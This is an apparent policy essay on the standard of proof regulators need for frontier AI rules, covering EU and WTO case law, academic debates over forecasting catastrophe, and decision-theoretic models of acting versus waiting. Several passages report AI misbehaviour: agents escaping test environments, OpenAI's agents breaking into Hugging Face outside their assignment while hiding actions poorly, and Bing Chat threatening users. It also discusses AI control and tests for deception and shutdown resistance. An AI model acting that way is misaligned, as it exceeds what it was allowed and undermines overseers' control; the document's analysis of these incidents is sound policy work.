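In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance set a minimum for the evidence a regulator needs. The Council, which represents national governments, had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic fed to farm animals to speed their growth. It feared that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people and make related medicines useless. The EU's scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health. The court held that a preventive measure cannot rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", meaning conjecture that nobody has verified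 scientifically. The scientific data available at the time had to back up the risk adequately, but did not have to prove conclusively that it was real or how large it was.

The court ruled against Pfizer. It accepted that the Council could consider an experiment in which resistance had passed between bacteria in live rats, even though the experiment had not convinced the committee. Authorities may reject expert advice in this way, but they must first obtain advice from excellent and independent scientists, and their reasons for rejecting it must be of comparable scientific quality.

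EU lawmakers answered part of the question for frontier models in the AI Act of 2024. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread widely and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Because foreseeable effects count, the definition could cover loss of control before it has harmed anyone. The Act's preamble also mentions models that copy themselves.

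The Act also shifts much of the burden of proof. It presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than a set amount of computation, and a developer seeking an exemption must offer substantiated arguments. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them and reduce the risks, and the Commission does not first have to show that a particular model is dangerous. Under the Act, the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" to require further safety measures after its own evaluation. It is a natural inference, though not part of the Act, that a court would read this requirement in the light of *Pfizer*.

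Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2022) argued in *Of Hypothesis and Facts* that the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act did not keep the Commission's 2015 promise to base its measures on evidence. The draft sorted uses of AI by level of risk and set strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and law enforcement. In a 2020 public consultation, about 38% of 1,216 respondents agreed with a focus on high-risk AI and 27% disagreed. When the Commission asked about its definition of high risk, 63% gave no answer. Grozdanovski and De Cooman concluded that the Commission had mainly followed a strategy it already had.

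A consultation is a poor test of this because it records opinions, not the likelihood of harm. The critics' better point is that the Commission did not clearly explain how it derived its categories from its evidence. Their criticism also concerns uses of AI in the 2021 draft. Lawmakers added the rules on systemic risk later, so the criticism does not show that those rules lacked evidence.

### World trade law: food, goods and services

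A safety rule can also keep foreign products out of a market, which may bring it under the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's most detailed rules on scientific evidence are in the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement), which covers food safety and animal and plant pests and diseases. The agreement does not cover AI models, so its case law is useful here only as a comparison.

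In *EC–Hormones* (1998), the US and Canada challenged a European ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. Under the WTO's SPS Agreement, a country must base such a measure on a risk assessment. The WTO's Appellate Body held that the precautionary principle did not override this duty. It also held that a country could not rely on the theoretical uncertainty that always remains because science can never prove a substance absolutely safe. But the Appellate Body set no minimum size of risk and let governments rely on a respected minority of scientists. It also counted risks "in human societies as they actually exist", as well as those that a laboratory can measure.

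Europe lost the WTO dispute over hormone-treated beef because its evidence was too general. Its studies showed that the hormones could cause cancer, but did not examine residues in meat from treated cattle. Studies in which researchers told AI models to deceive have a similar gap, because they do not examine whether models deceive without being told to.

Europe had not relied on Article 5.7 of the agreement, which allows provisional measures. In a 1999 case about Japan's fruit imports, the Appellate Body set out four conditions for such measures. The scientific evidence must be insufficient, and the measure must be based on the relevant information available. The country must then seek the information it lacks and review the measure within a reasonable time.

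Two other agreements could apply to AI. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) applies to goods, so it could cover a safety rule for a robot or medical device with a built-in AI model. Such a rule must not discriminate against foreign products, and it must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, such as human safety or national security, given the risks of not achieving it. Governments should consider the available scientific and technical information, but they have no separate duty to base the rule on a risk assessment.

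Most people use frontier models over the internet, which looks more like a service. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) generally forbids a government to favour one member country's suppliers over another's. A government must open its market and treat foreign suppliers no less favourably than domestic ones only in sectors where it has made commitments. If a rule breaks any of these duties, the government can still defend it as necessary to protect life, health or public order. For public order, it must show a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. A separate exception covers essential security interests.

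We can only infer how these agreements would apply to a rule on frontier models. WTO members have not settled whether a downloaded file, such as a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), is a good or a service. Enforcement is also uncertain. The Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, so a losing government can often block a ruling by appealing it.

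### One testing rule under three systems

Suppose a government requires developers to test every frontier model before release for a tendency to deceive its overseers or resist shutdown, and to send the results to a public authority. The rule bans nothing, and the only evidence for it comes from laboratory studies. The legal tests are settled for lead, benzene, antibiotics and beef, but we can only predict how they would apply to this rule.

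If Congress wrote the rule into a statute, the evidence would very probably be enough. If an agency wrote the rule, the outcome would depend on the statute it used. Suppose its officials estimate a 30% chance that the laboratory results carry over to real use, and a one in 100 chance of a very serious accident in a given year if they do. If the results do not carry over, the chance of such an accident is close to zero, so the overall chance is about three in 1,000. Under a statute with the word "endanger", the agency could argue that this is enough to justify acting against so grave a harm, provided it could give a rational basis for both estimates.

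Under the Benzene test, a challenger would argue that the agency puts the chance of no significant risk at 70%. The agency could answer that a chance of three in 1,000 is itself a significant risk, and that it is sure of that figure. The three justices who wrote "more likely than not" did not choose between these readings, and they were interpreting a different statute.

In the EU, the AI Act already requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk. If lawmakers had to adopt the testing rule again, they could rely on *Pfizer*. Laboratory studies are scientific data, as the rat experiment was, and a duty to test is much milder than the ban that the court upheld. Officials could still lose on procedural grounds if they ignored the studies' low external validity, or an expert committee's doubts about it. They might avoid this by explaining why the results still mattered.

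If the SPS Agreement applied to AI, the studies might well be too general to count as a risk assessment, and the government would have to defend its rule as provisional while it sought better evidence. Under the agreements that could apply, the dispute would be more about trade than science. If the rule covered a robot with a built-in model, a foreign government could ask why the authority would not accept tests from a competent laboratory abroad. If it covered a model that people use over the internet, it might not breach any of these agreements as long as it treated all developers alike.

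A ban on release would be harder to defend. In *US–Gambling* (2005), the Appellate Body treated an American ban on remote gambling as a quota of zero, which broke a US commitment to open that market. It accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals, but the defence did not fully succeed because the US had not shown that the ban applied equally to American companies taking remote bets on horse races.

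## Arguments for demanding more or less proof

The law often lets officials either act on weak evidence or wait for better evidence, so how much proof to require is a policy question. Much of the disagreement is about which mistakes would be harder to undo.

### The case for waiting until harms are understood

*Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, by a chartered engineer writing as prof serious (2026), warns against rules based on conjecture about what a technology might do. The writer accepts safety codes, and even criminal penalties, where engineers have a credible technical basis for expecting a failure, but worries that a well-publicised fear becomes a fixed constraint before anyone understands how the harm would happen or how large it would be. Engineers then design their systems around that constraint. A legislature can later repeal the rule, but the designs may be much harder to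 undo.

Unregulated technology can also become hard to change. Bommasani and colleagues describe how the internet's designers built it for a small, trusted community and gave it weak security. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines on the network, and within a day it had compromised 5–10% of them. The weaknesses remained when the internet became commercial, and by then they were much harder to fix.

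The essay's second argument is that restrictions can preserve the ignorance that led to them, because if a rule prevents people from experimenting with a technology, nobody learns whether the original fear was justified. This is a serious objection to a ban on building or studying a model, but a weak one to a duty to test models, since testing produces the missing information.

Rules may also protect large companies from competition. Existing businesses can organise and lobby, while people who would benefit from a product that hasn't been built don't yet know they would. Compliance costs can also favour large companies, even if nobody intends it. Spending $2 million on compliance takes 0.2% of a $1 billion budget but 10% of a $20 million one. This matters less for a standard that covers only frontier models, because their developers already spend hundreds of millions of dollars on each model,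 but it is a good reason to keep small developers out of scope.

Instead of early restrictions, prof serious proposes an observatory with technical staff, access to data, and reports of incidents and near misses. It could go directly to bodies with the power to quickly order changes to a system or restrict a particular use. Those bodies could act on test results before anyone was hurt. This concedes a good deal to supporters of early regulation. Companies may not hand over their data voluntarily, so a legislature would probably have to require it before the harm occurred. The essay is therefore a better argument against early restrictions than against early regulation in general.

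### Whether anyone can estimate the chance of catastrophe

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) criticised forecasts of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They start from the principle that a government should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. If a government stops companies from releasing models openly, they argue, it owes the people this harms an explanation, and an expert's unexplained number is not enough. They consider three ways to justify such a number and find that none works.

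One way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Forecasters have tried to find one for AI in the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these helps to predict whether people will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. They admit that no reference class is perfect and that the difference between these and the insurer's is one of degree.

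This objection is convincing for extinction, but minimum safety standards usually deal with less extreme events. Agents have already escaped from test environments, and models have helped people break into companies. Regulators can begin to estimate how often such events happen, even if they cannot use those estimates to work out the probability of extinction.

Another way is to rely on a tested theory. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. For AI, some forecasters have assumed that a system as capable as a person would need about as much computation as a human brain. This assumption is much less reliable, and it does not address loss of control.

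Another problem, which a reader raised in a comment on the essay, is that AI risk has no clear baseline. We can estimate the danger from an asteroid if nobody acts, and then how much a deflection mission would reduce it. With AI, it is unclear what doing nothing would mean, because developers try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. The lack of a baseline may matter more to a regulator than the missing theory, because even an accurate probability of catastrophe would not show how much a particular rule reduced it.

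The last way is to trust forecasters with good records. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median among "superforecasters", people with strong records on other questions, was 0.38%, and about three-quarters of them gave 1% or less.

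Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasting records cannot settle whose estimates of rare risks are right. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. It would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead. Someone could therefore greatly overstate rare risks and still have an excellent record.

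These numbers are so large partly because only about one event in a hundred in the thought experiment is rare enough for the two forecasters to differ. A test that used only rare events would be much faster. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated disasters and none happened, we would have reason to doubt the forecasts, because that result had only about a 5% chance if they were right. But we do not have 300 events that resemble an AI catastrophe, so the faster test would not help much here.

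Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The two set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, arguing that people who want to restrict freedom have to justify their numbers. That is a position on who should carry the burden of proof, and it does not show that the true risk is low.

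Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. Another reader asked whether the same uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and a sensible policy should also work if the risk turns out to be high. This reply seems right. Narayanan and Kapoor also said that restrictions would probably increase the risk, which is itself a forecast that needs support.

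*Big bang, low bar*, a response to a *Nature* editorial calling for less talk of an AI doomsday, argues for requiring less proof when the stakes are extreme. But under this approach, a large enough disaster can seem to justify anything. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. A regulator can avoid this problem by requiring some scientific evidence before considering severity, roughly as the EU court did in *Pfizer*.

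### The case against waiting for proof

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object to a standard of proof so high that it prevents regulators from getting the evidence they need, not to evidence itself. They distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because labels, records and risk assessments help reduce that uncertainty. They list 15 process measures, including model registration and incident reporting.

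They also argue that the existing evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sent threatening messages to some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what went wrong. Companies even have a reason not to write problems down, since lawyers can use internal warnings against them in court.

Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult a group of people, but the same model may still associate that group with worse jobs or character traits. Researchers tend to study the harms they already know about. Work on fairness has concentrated on Western concerns such as race and gender, and may miss problems in India, where caste, religion and 22 official languages also matter.

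A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think this record was part of why engineers' warnings were neglected. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety. If every launch carried the same risk, nine successes in a row would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 28%.

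The final source of bias is the research community. A study of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019 found that they overwhelmingly emphasised performance over users' rights and ethical principles. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Much academic research also depends on money from technology companies.

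These biases could make some AI risks look smaller than they are and others look larger. Selective disclosure and industry funding probably hide some harms, while the self-selection that Narayanan and Kapoor describe could inflate estimates of extinction risk. A regulator therefore cannot correct for bias by assuming that every risk is larger than it seems, and has to ask who produced each piece of evidence and what they stood to gain.

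Some object that the measures Casper and colleagues propose would burden developers. They respond that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do some of the most demanding ones, though this is weaker evidence about the burden on smaller companies. Another objection is that information from process rules will lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. The reply is fair, but misleading test results can also persuade people.

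### How far the tobacco and fossil-fuel comparisons hold

Casper and colleagues warn that industries have often called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to "take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence" against tobacco. Casper and colleagues print his words without his name, next to a 1990 argument against climate policy and a 2024 letter from members of Congress against California's SB 1047, and invite readers to guess which is which.

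The quotations sound alike, but someone who honestly thought the evidence was weak would use the same words as someone who wanted to hide strong evidence. To tell them apart, we have to know what evidence existed at the time and who had it.

Bommasani and colleagues show that the evidence of tobacco's harm was already substantial in the 1950s. A 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found that the death rate was 52% higher among smokers. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first US regulation, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on cigarette packs. After a settlement in 1998, the companies faced payments estimated at $200–240 billion over 25 years.

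Fossil-fuel companies also knew more than they admitted. In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. Researchers at ExxonMobil later made projections of global warming, most of which proved accurate, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain. An engineer warned the petroleum institute's task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later, in 1980, the institute published an optimistic booklet about fossil fuels.

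The comparison works best for the private information that AI developers hold. Both histories suggest that governments should not rely on companies to volunteer bad news. This supports requiring them to disclose safety information and allow independent checks.

The comparison with tobacco and oil companies gives much less support to the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe. The case against smoking rested on studies of people who had died, and physics supported the case for global warming. No one has shown that AI companies are hiding comparable evidence about extinction. Bommasani and colleagues explicitly decline to suggest that AI developers have the same motives as tobacco or oil companies. Many AI leaders have publicised the danger. In May 2023, chief executives and leading scientists signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.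 But a company may warn about AI in general and still oppose a rule that would cost it money.

The examples of tobacco and fossil fuels are also selective, because the danger turned out to be real in both cases. Casper and colleagues do not count false alarms, so their examples cannot show how often a demand for more evidence leads to a harmful delay.

They are suspicious of a 2024 article in which 17 researchers called for a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy". Five of the 17, including a vice president at Meta, had for-profit ties that the article did not disclose. A note was later added to the article that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Readers should have been told about these ties, but having them does not refute the argument. Two of the five, Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, later helped produce the California report, which takes a more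 moderate position.

### Counting more things as evidence

Bommasani and colleagues would still require evidence, but they would accept theory, simulation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) as well as recorded harm. They cite building codes, seat belts and pesticide rules as regulation that helped both innovation and public trust. They write that such rules can work well when they address "scientifically validated or widely hypothesized harms". But "widely hypothesized" is a very low bar, since media repetition can make a fear widespread.

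Bommasani and colleagues also recommend that policymakers concentrate on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. They see the lack of understanding of this risk as a reason for policies that generate evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also focuses on marginal risk, but wants governments to keep the existing rules until they understand it, according to Casper and colleagues.

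In July 2025, 20 scholars published a similar proposal in *Science*. The lead author, Rishi Bommasani, explained in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that health policy may rely on randomised trials while economic policy accepts forecasts, so AI policymakers first have to decide what counts as credible evidence. He acknowledged that people have used demands for evidence to block regulation. The scholars want governments to speed up the search for evidence through more disclosure, outside testing before release and legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith.

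Narayanan was one of the 20, which is consistent with his essay on probabilities, in which he opposes restrictions that rest on unreliable forecasts but not policies that would be useful whatever the risk. Casper and colleagues would support many of the same measures, so there is wide agreement that a regulator needs less proof to demand information than to forbid something.

Some rules both impose a process and restrict what developers may do. A duty to test a model and publish the results is a process rule, but it becomes a restriction if the developer may not release the model until it passes. Even a test that nobody can fail may delay a product by months. A regulator should therefore judge a rule by what it prevents people from doing, whatever it is called.

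Transformer argued in 2024 for another compromise, if-then commitments, in which developers or governments agree in advance that specific protections must follow if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. People who disagree about whether the ability will ever appear can still agree on what to do if it does. The article argued against waiting for a disaster, because we hope never to have that kind of evidence. It favoured a law requiring companies to write and keep such commitments, but said it was too early to set the triggers in law. If-then commitments still leave room for argument about proof, since someone has to decide whether a test result is strong enough evidence to trigger the protections.

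Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, defends high standards of proof even though she is much more worried about extinction than Narayanan and Kapoor are. She compares science to a court, where judges exclude rumours about a defendant, even though they may contain some real information, because admitting them would make the system easier to abuse. Scientists have similarly strict norms, such as peer review and replication, which make science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, about 80 years before scientists reached something like a consensus. But Cotra expects that if policymakers relaxed the norms, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write good AI rules.

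She also thinks that these norms have "a serious chance of getting us killed" because AI is moving so fast. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, AI tools seemed to slow experienced software developers down. When METR tried to repeat the study with newer tools, some participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they did not want to do their usual tasks without AI, which spoiled the experiment before researchers could update the result.

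Cotra expects the evidence on AI risks to remain weaker than the evidence on smoking or climate change. She still hopes that scientists can agree on enough to support serious technical standards in time, partly because AI agents now provide so much behaviour to study. The tournament gives some reason to doubt that they can agree so quickly, since months of argument changed few minds. But the participants were arguing about events decades away, and they might agree sooner about systems they can test.

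### Whether speculative risks crowd out present harms

Some critics think that talk of catastrophe does damage even if it never leads to a bad rule. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), which cites Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, argues that stories about a superintelligent takeover distract regulators from the concentration of economic and computing power that is already happening. If this is true, a low standard of proof for speculative risks leaves people less protected from other harms.

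Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the US and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated different risks.

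The headlines about catastrophe strengthened people's belief that AI could cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. They did not reduce the belief that AI could cause immediate harms, and in the first experiment they increased it slightly. But in the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not appear again in the larger third experiment. All groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

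This is good evidence that worry about one risk does not automatically reduce worry about another, though it does not show what happens in a legislature. A person can worry about two things at once, but a committee can hold only so many hearings and an agency has limited staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open whether stories about existential risk affect institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

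*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looked for signs that attention to catastrophic AI risk distracts from present harms, and judged the claim largely unsupported. One of its examples is California, where Governor Newsom signed several laws on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024, the same year he vetoed SB 1047. The long argument over catastrophic risk did not stop the state from acting on present harms, but nobody knows how many other laws it might have passed if legislators had spent less time on SB 1047. A better test would compare budgets, staff and hearing time before and after a government took up catastrophic risks.

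Even without such a test, a regulator can ask how much of its own capacity a proposed rule would use. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recommends that policymakers spend most of their time and energy on more urgent risks while still making sure they understand existential risk. Some measures help with both kinds of risk, such as an incident-reporting system that can record fraud as well as escaped agents.

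### What the 2026 incidents changed

The clearest public change of view came from two leading sceptics, Narayanan and Kapoor. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argued in 2025 that people could keep AI under control without drastic policy interventions. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". They also wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while developers are still building and testing a model, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

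They now call for urgent action on AI-enabled cyberattacks, legal liability for what companies' agents do, and standards for how AI companies run themselves. They want more investment in AI control, meaning security measures that limit what an agent can do even if it tries to misbehave. They have not accepted that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic and still prefer to deal with specific dangers one at a time.

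Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents also support their earlier claim that dangerous abilities develop gradually enough for people to notice. The agents attracted attention while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their actions. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because we mostly hear about the agents that hid badly, and METR could not rule out tampering it had missed.

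One can support stricter testing without accepting frightening descriptions of the agents. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, objected to a viral description of them as secret civilisations. He quoted the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who found the dramatic language misleading but agreed that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" and that companies needed much better testing and isolation.

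Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, blamed the panic on people who had accepted the industry's own account of how powerful its agents were. He argued that the agents were not really cheating or hacking, but following a logical path that OpenAI had failed to block. OpenAI's failure is well established, but the agents could still have been cheating or hacking, since they had recognised that the attack was outside their assignment.

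In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) share Singh's objection to talk of rogue agents. They fear that such talk will draw attention away from managers' decisions and so weaken the official investigations, which by November included inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general.

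The essay by prof serious appeared in October but does not mention the incidents. The observatory it proposes would have had grounds to act on them, because it could respond to test results and near misses as well as harm.

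## Deciding whether to act now, wait or gather evidence

A regulator who takes a risk seriously still has to choose between adopting a rule now, waiting, and gathering more evidence. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have proposed several ways to make this choice. They differ mostly in how much the regulator needs to know to use them.

### Weighing expected costs and benefits

Economists usually compare the cost of a rule with the losses it should prevent. Suppose a disaster has a yearly probability p and would cause a loss L, and a rule costing C a year would reduce that probability by a share r. The rule prevents an expected loss of p × r × L a year, which exceeds its cost if p is greater than C/(rL). With invented figures, if the rule costs $2 billion a year and removes a fifth of the risk of a $1 trillion disaster, the break-even probability is $2 billion divided by $200 billion, or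 1% a year.

The regulator then only has to judge whether the probability is above or below 1%, which is easier than estimating it. If all informed estimates are on the same side of 1%, the exact number doesn't matter. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are so unreliable that they will often fall on both sides. When they do, the regulator can look for a cheaper rule. A reporting duty that cost $50 million and removed only 1% of the risk would break even at a probability of 0.5%.

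People argue a lot about p, but r may be just as uncertain. If the $2 billion rule removed 5% of the risk instead of 20%, it would break even at p = 4%.

### Precaution and Sunstein's objection

Regulators can apply the precautionary principle without estimating a probability, but its versions differ greatly in strength. The weak version, which governments adopted for environmental damage in the 1992 Rio Declaration, only bars regulators from using uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They must still know that the threat is serious and that the measure is cost-effective. In 1998, scientists and environmentalists meeting at Wingspread, Wisconsin, wrote a stronger version. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

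*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, described the principle as a reason to regulate the release of a new technology strictly, as governments do with drugs, which is close to the strong version. It repeated criticisms that the principle lacks a sound logical foundation, distorts priorities and can justify protectionism, and it preferred rules for specific uses of AI.

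The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known logical objection to strong precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that it forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each one carries risks. If a government bans nuclear power, people may burn more coal. If it delays a drug to test it further, patients may die waiting. Similarly, delaying an AI model that finds software flaws could leave hospitals exposed to attackers who use other models. Sunstein thought strong precaution seems to give guidance only because people notice some of these risks and overlook the rest.

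One reply is that the objection does not affect the weak version, which Sunstein himself accepted. But that version gives a regulator little help in choosing what to do.

The philosopher Daniel Steel defended a more demanding version in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argued that regulators should apply the same standard to a precaution as to the threat it addresses. Suppose a regulator's standard is to act against any scientifically plausible threat of mass casualties. It could not use that standard to justify a rule that might itself plausibly cause mass casualties, but it could justify one that would only cost money and delay some products. When the harms on one side are clearly worse, this approach avoids the paralysis that Sunstein described.

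The reply works less well when both sides fear a catastrophe. Some people oppose strict AI rules in the US because they think a hostile state would then build the most powerful systems first. If that threat is as plausible and grave as the one the rules address, Steel's test does not favour either side, and the regulator must again compare likelihoods.

### Preparing for the worst case

Under maximin, a regulator picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The regulator needs a list of possible outcomes but not their probabilities. A regulator using maximin would reject the $2 billion rule in the earlier example. The rule makes a disaster less likely but still possible, so the worst outcome is a loss of $1 trillion plus the $2 billion, compared with $1 trillion without the rule. If the $2 billion instead paid for emergency plans that limited the damage to $800 billion, the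 regulator would spend it, even if the chance of a disaster were one in a billion.

Under another decision rule, minimax regret, the regulator chooses the option with the smallest worst-case loss compared with the best choice in hindsight. Adopting the safety rule would cost $2 billion more than leaving it out if no disaster was coming, while leaving it out would cost $998 billion more than adopting it if it would have prevented a disaster. The regulator therefore adopts the safety rule, again without considering how likely a disaster is.

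Few people would want to use either method for every imaginable danger. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on the work of John Rawls, proposed limits in 2006. He would use maximin only if there are no reliable probabilities, the cautious option gives up relatively little that people care about, and the other options could realistically lead to unacceptable outcomes. For AI, people will probably disagree most about how much they would lose by being cautious. Someone who expects AI to cure major diseases will think a long pause would sacrifice a great deal, but that is harder to argue about a few weeks of testing.

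### When a year's delay is worth it

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that keeping options open can be valuable when a decision is hard to reverse and better information is on its way. They were writing about developing natural areas, which are hard to restore. For AI, their argument favours early rules if harm would be permanent, but it favours waiting if compliance would require large investments that companies could not recover after a repeal.

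Suppose there is a 10% chance that a risk is real. If it is, the chance of a disaster is 5% each year; otherwise it is zero. A disaster would again cost $1 trillion, and the rule would cost $2 billion a year but now remove half of the risk.

If the regulator doesn't know whether the risk is real, it puts the chance of a disaster without the rule at 0.5% a year. Adopting the rule prevents an expected loss of $2.5 billion a year and costs $2 billion, a net gain of $0.5 billion. A regulator that knew the truth first would adopt the rule only if the risk were real. The rule would then prevent $25 billion in expected losses for $2 billion, a gain of $23 billion. There is a 10% chance that the risk is real, so the expected gain is $2.3 billion a year. Knowing the truth is worth the difference, $1.8 billion a year, because there is a 90% chance that it avoids an unnecessary $2 billion expense.

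The value of a delay depends on what the regulator would learn from it:

| Course of action | Gain in the first year | Gain in each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule now and learn nothing | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Wait a year and learn the truth | $0 | $2.3 billion |
| Adopt the rule now and learn the truth within a year | $0.5 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | $0 | $0.5 billion |

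If the regulator can learn the truth only by waiting, a delay costs $0.5 billion once and, if the regulator does learn the truth, gains $1.8 billion in every later year. If the rule would matter for only one more year, the delay is worthwhile when the chance of learning the truth is at least 28%. If the rule would matter for five more years, a 6% chance is enough.

But this argument for waiting assumes that adopting the rule would stop the regulator from learning, or that nobody could repeal it. If the regulator will find out within a year whether the risk is real, with or without the rule, and repeal is free, it should adopt the rule now and repeal it if the risk turns out not to be real. Waiting would then make sense only if repeal cost more than about $0.56 billion. There is a 90% chance that the regulator would want to repeal the rule, so above that amount the expected cost of repeal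 would exceed the first year's gain.

The case for delay no longer holds if the rule itself produces the knowledge, for example by requiring developers to test their models and report the results. The regulator then learns the truth only by adopting the rule. Waiting loses $0.5 billion in the first year and postpones the benefits of knowing.

A regulator could also begin with a duty that only produces evidence. For example, a testing duty might cost $0.3 billion, remove none of the risk and reveal the truth about that risk within a year. Compared with adopting the full rule without that evidence, it would do $0.8 billion worse in the first year but $1.8 billion better in every later year.

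Real tests are less reliable than this. Suppose a study detects a real danger 80% of the time but raises a false alarm 40% of the time when there is no danger. A regulator who adopted the rule only after a positive result would gain an expected $1.12 billion a year, still more than twice the gain from acting without the study.

The example's result also depends on the assumed 10% chance that the risk is real. If the chance were 5%, adopting the rule without knowing whether the risk is real would lose $0.75 billion a year, and waiting to find out would cost nothing. The break-even chance is 8%, and nobody can estimate it precisely enough to tell 8% from 10%.

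The example also treats a disaster as a loss of money from which society recovers, and it values a small chance of an enormous loss the same as a certain loss of the expected amount. It keeps the danger constant, although models are becoming more capable. It leaves out who pays, how other countries respond and whether the rule creates new risks. A one-year delay adds a one-in-400 chance of disaster in the example, and if that disaster could end civilisation, the delay might be far worse than the example's figures show.

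### Three economic models with different advice

Economists have built more detailed models of the same choice, and their advice conflicts. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) recommends adopting AI slowly. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back, and the damage they suffer grows with the technology's power. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none will occur, so it is best to start with the sectors where the possible damage is smallest and add others later.

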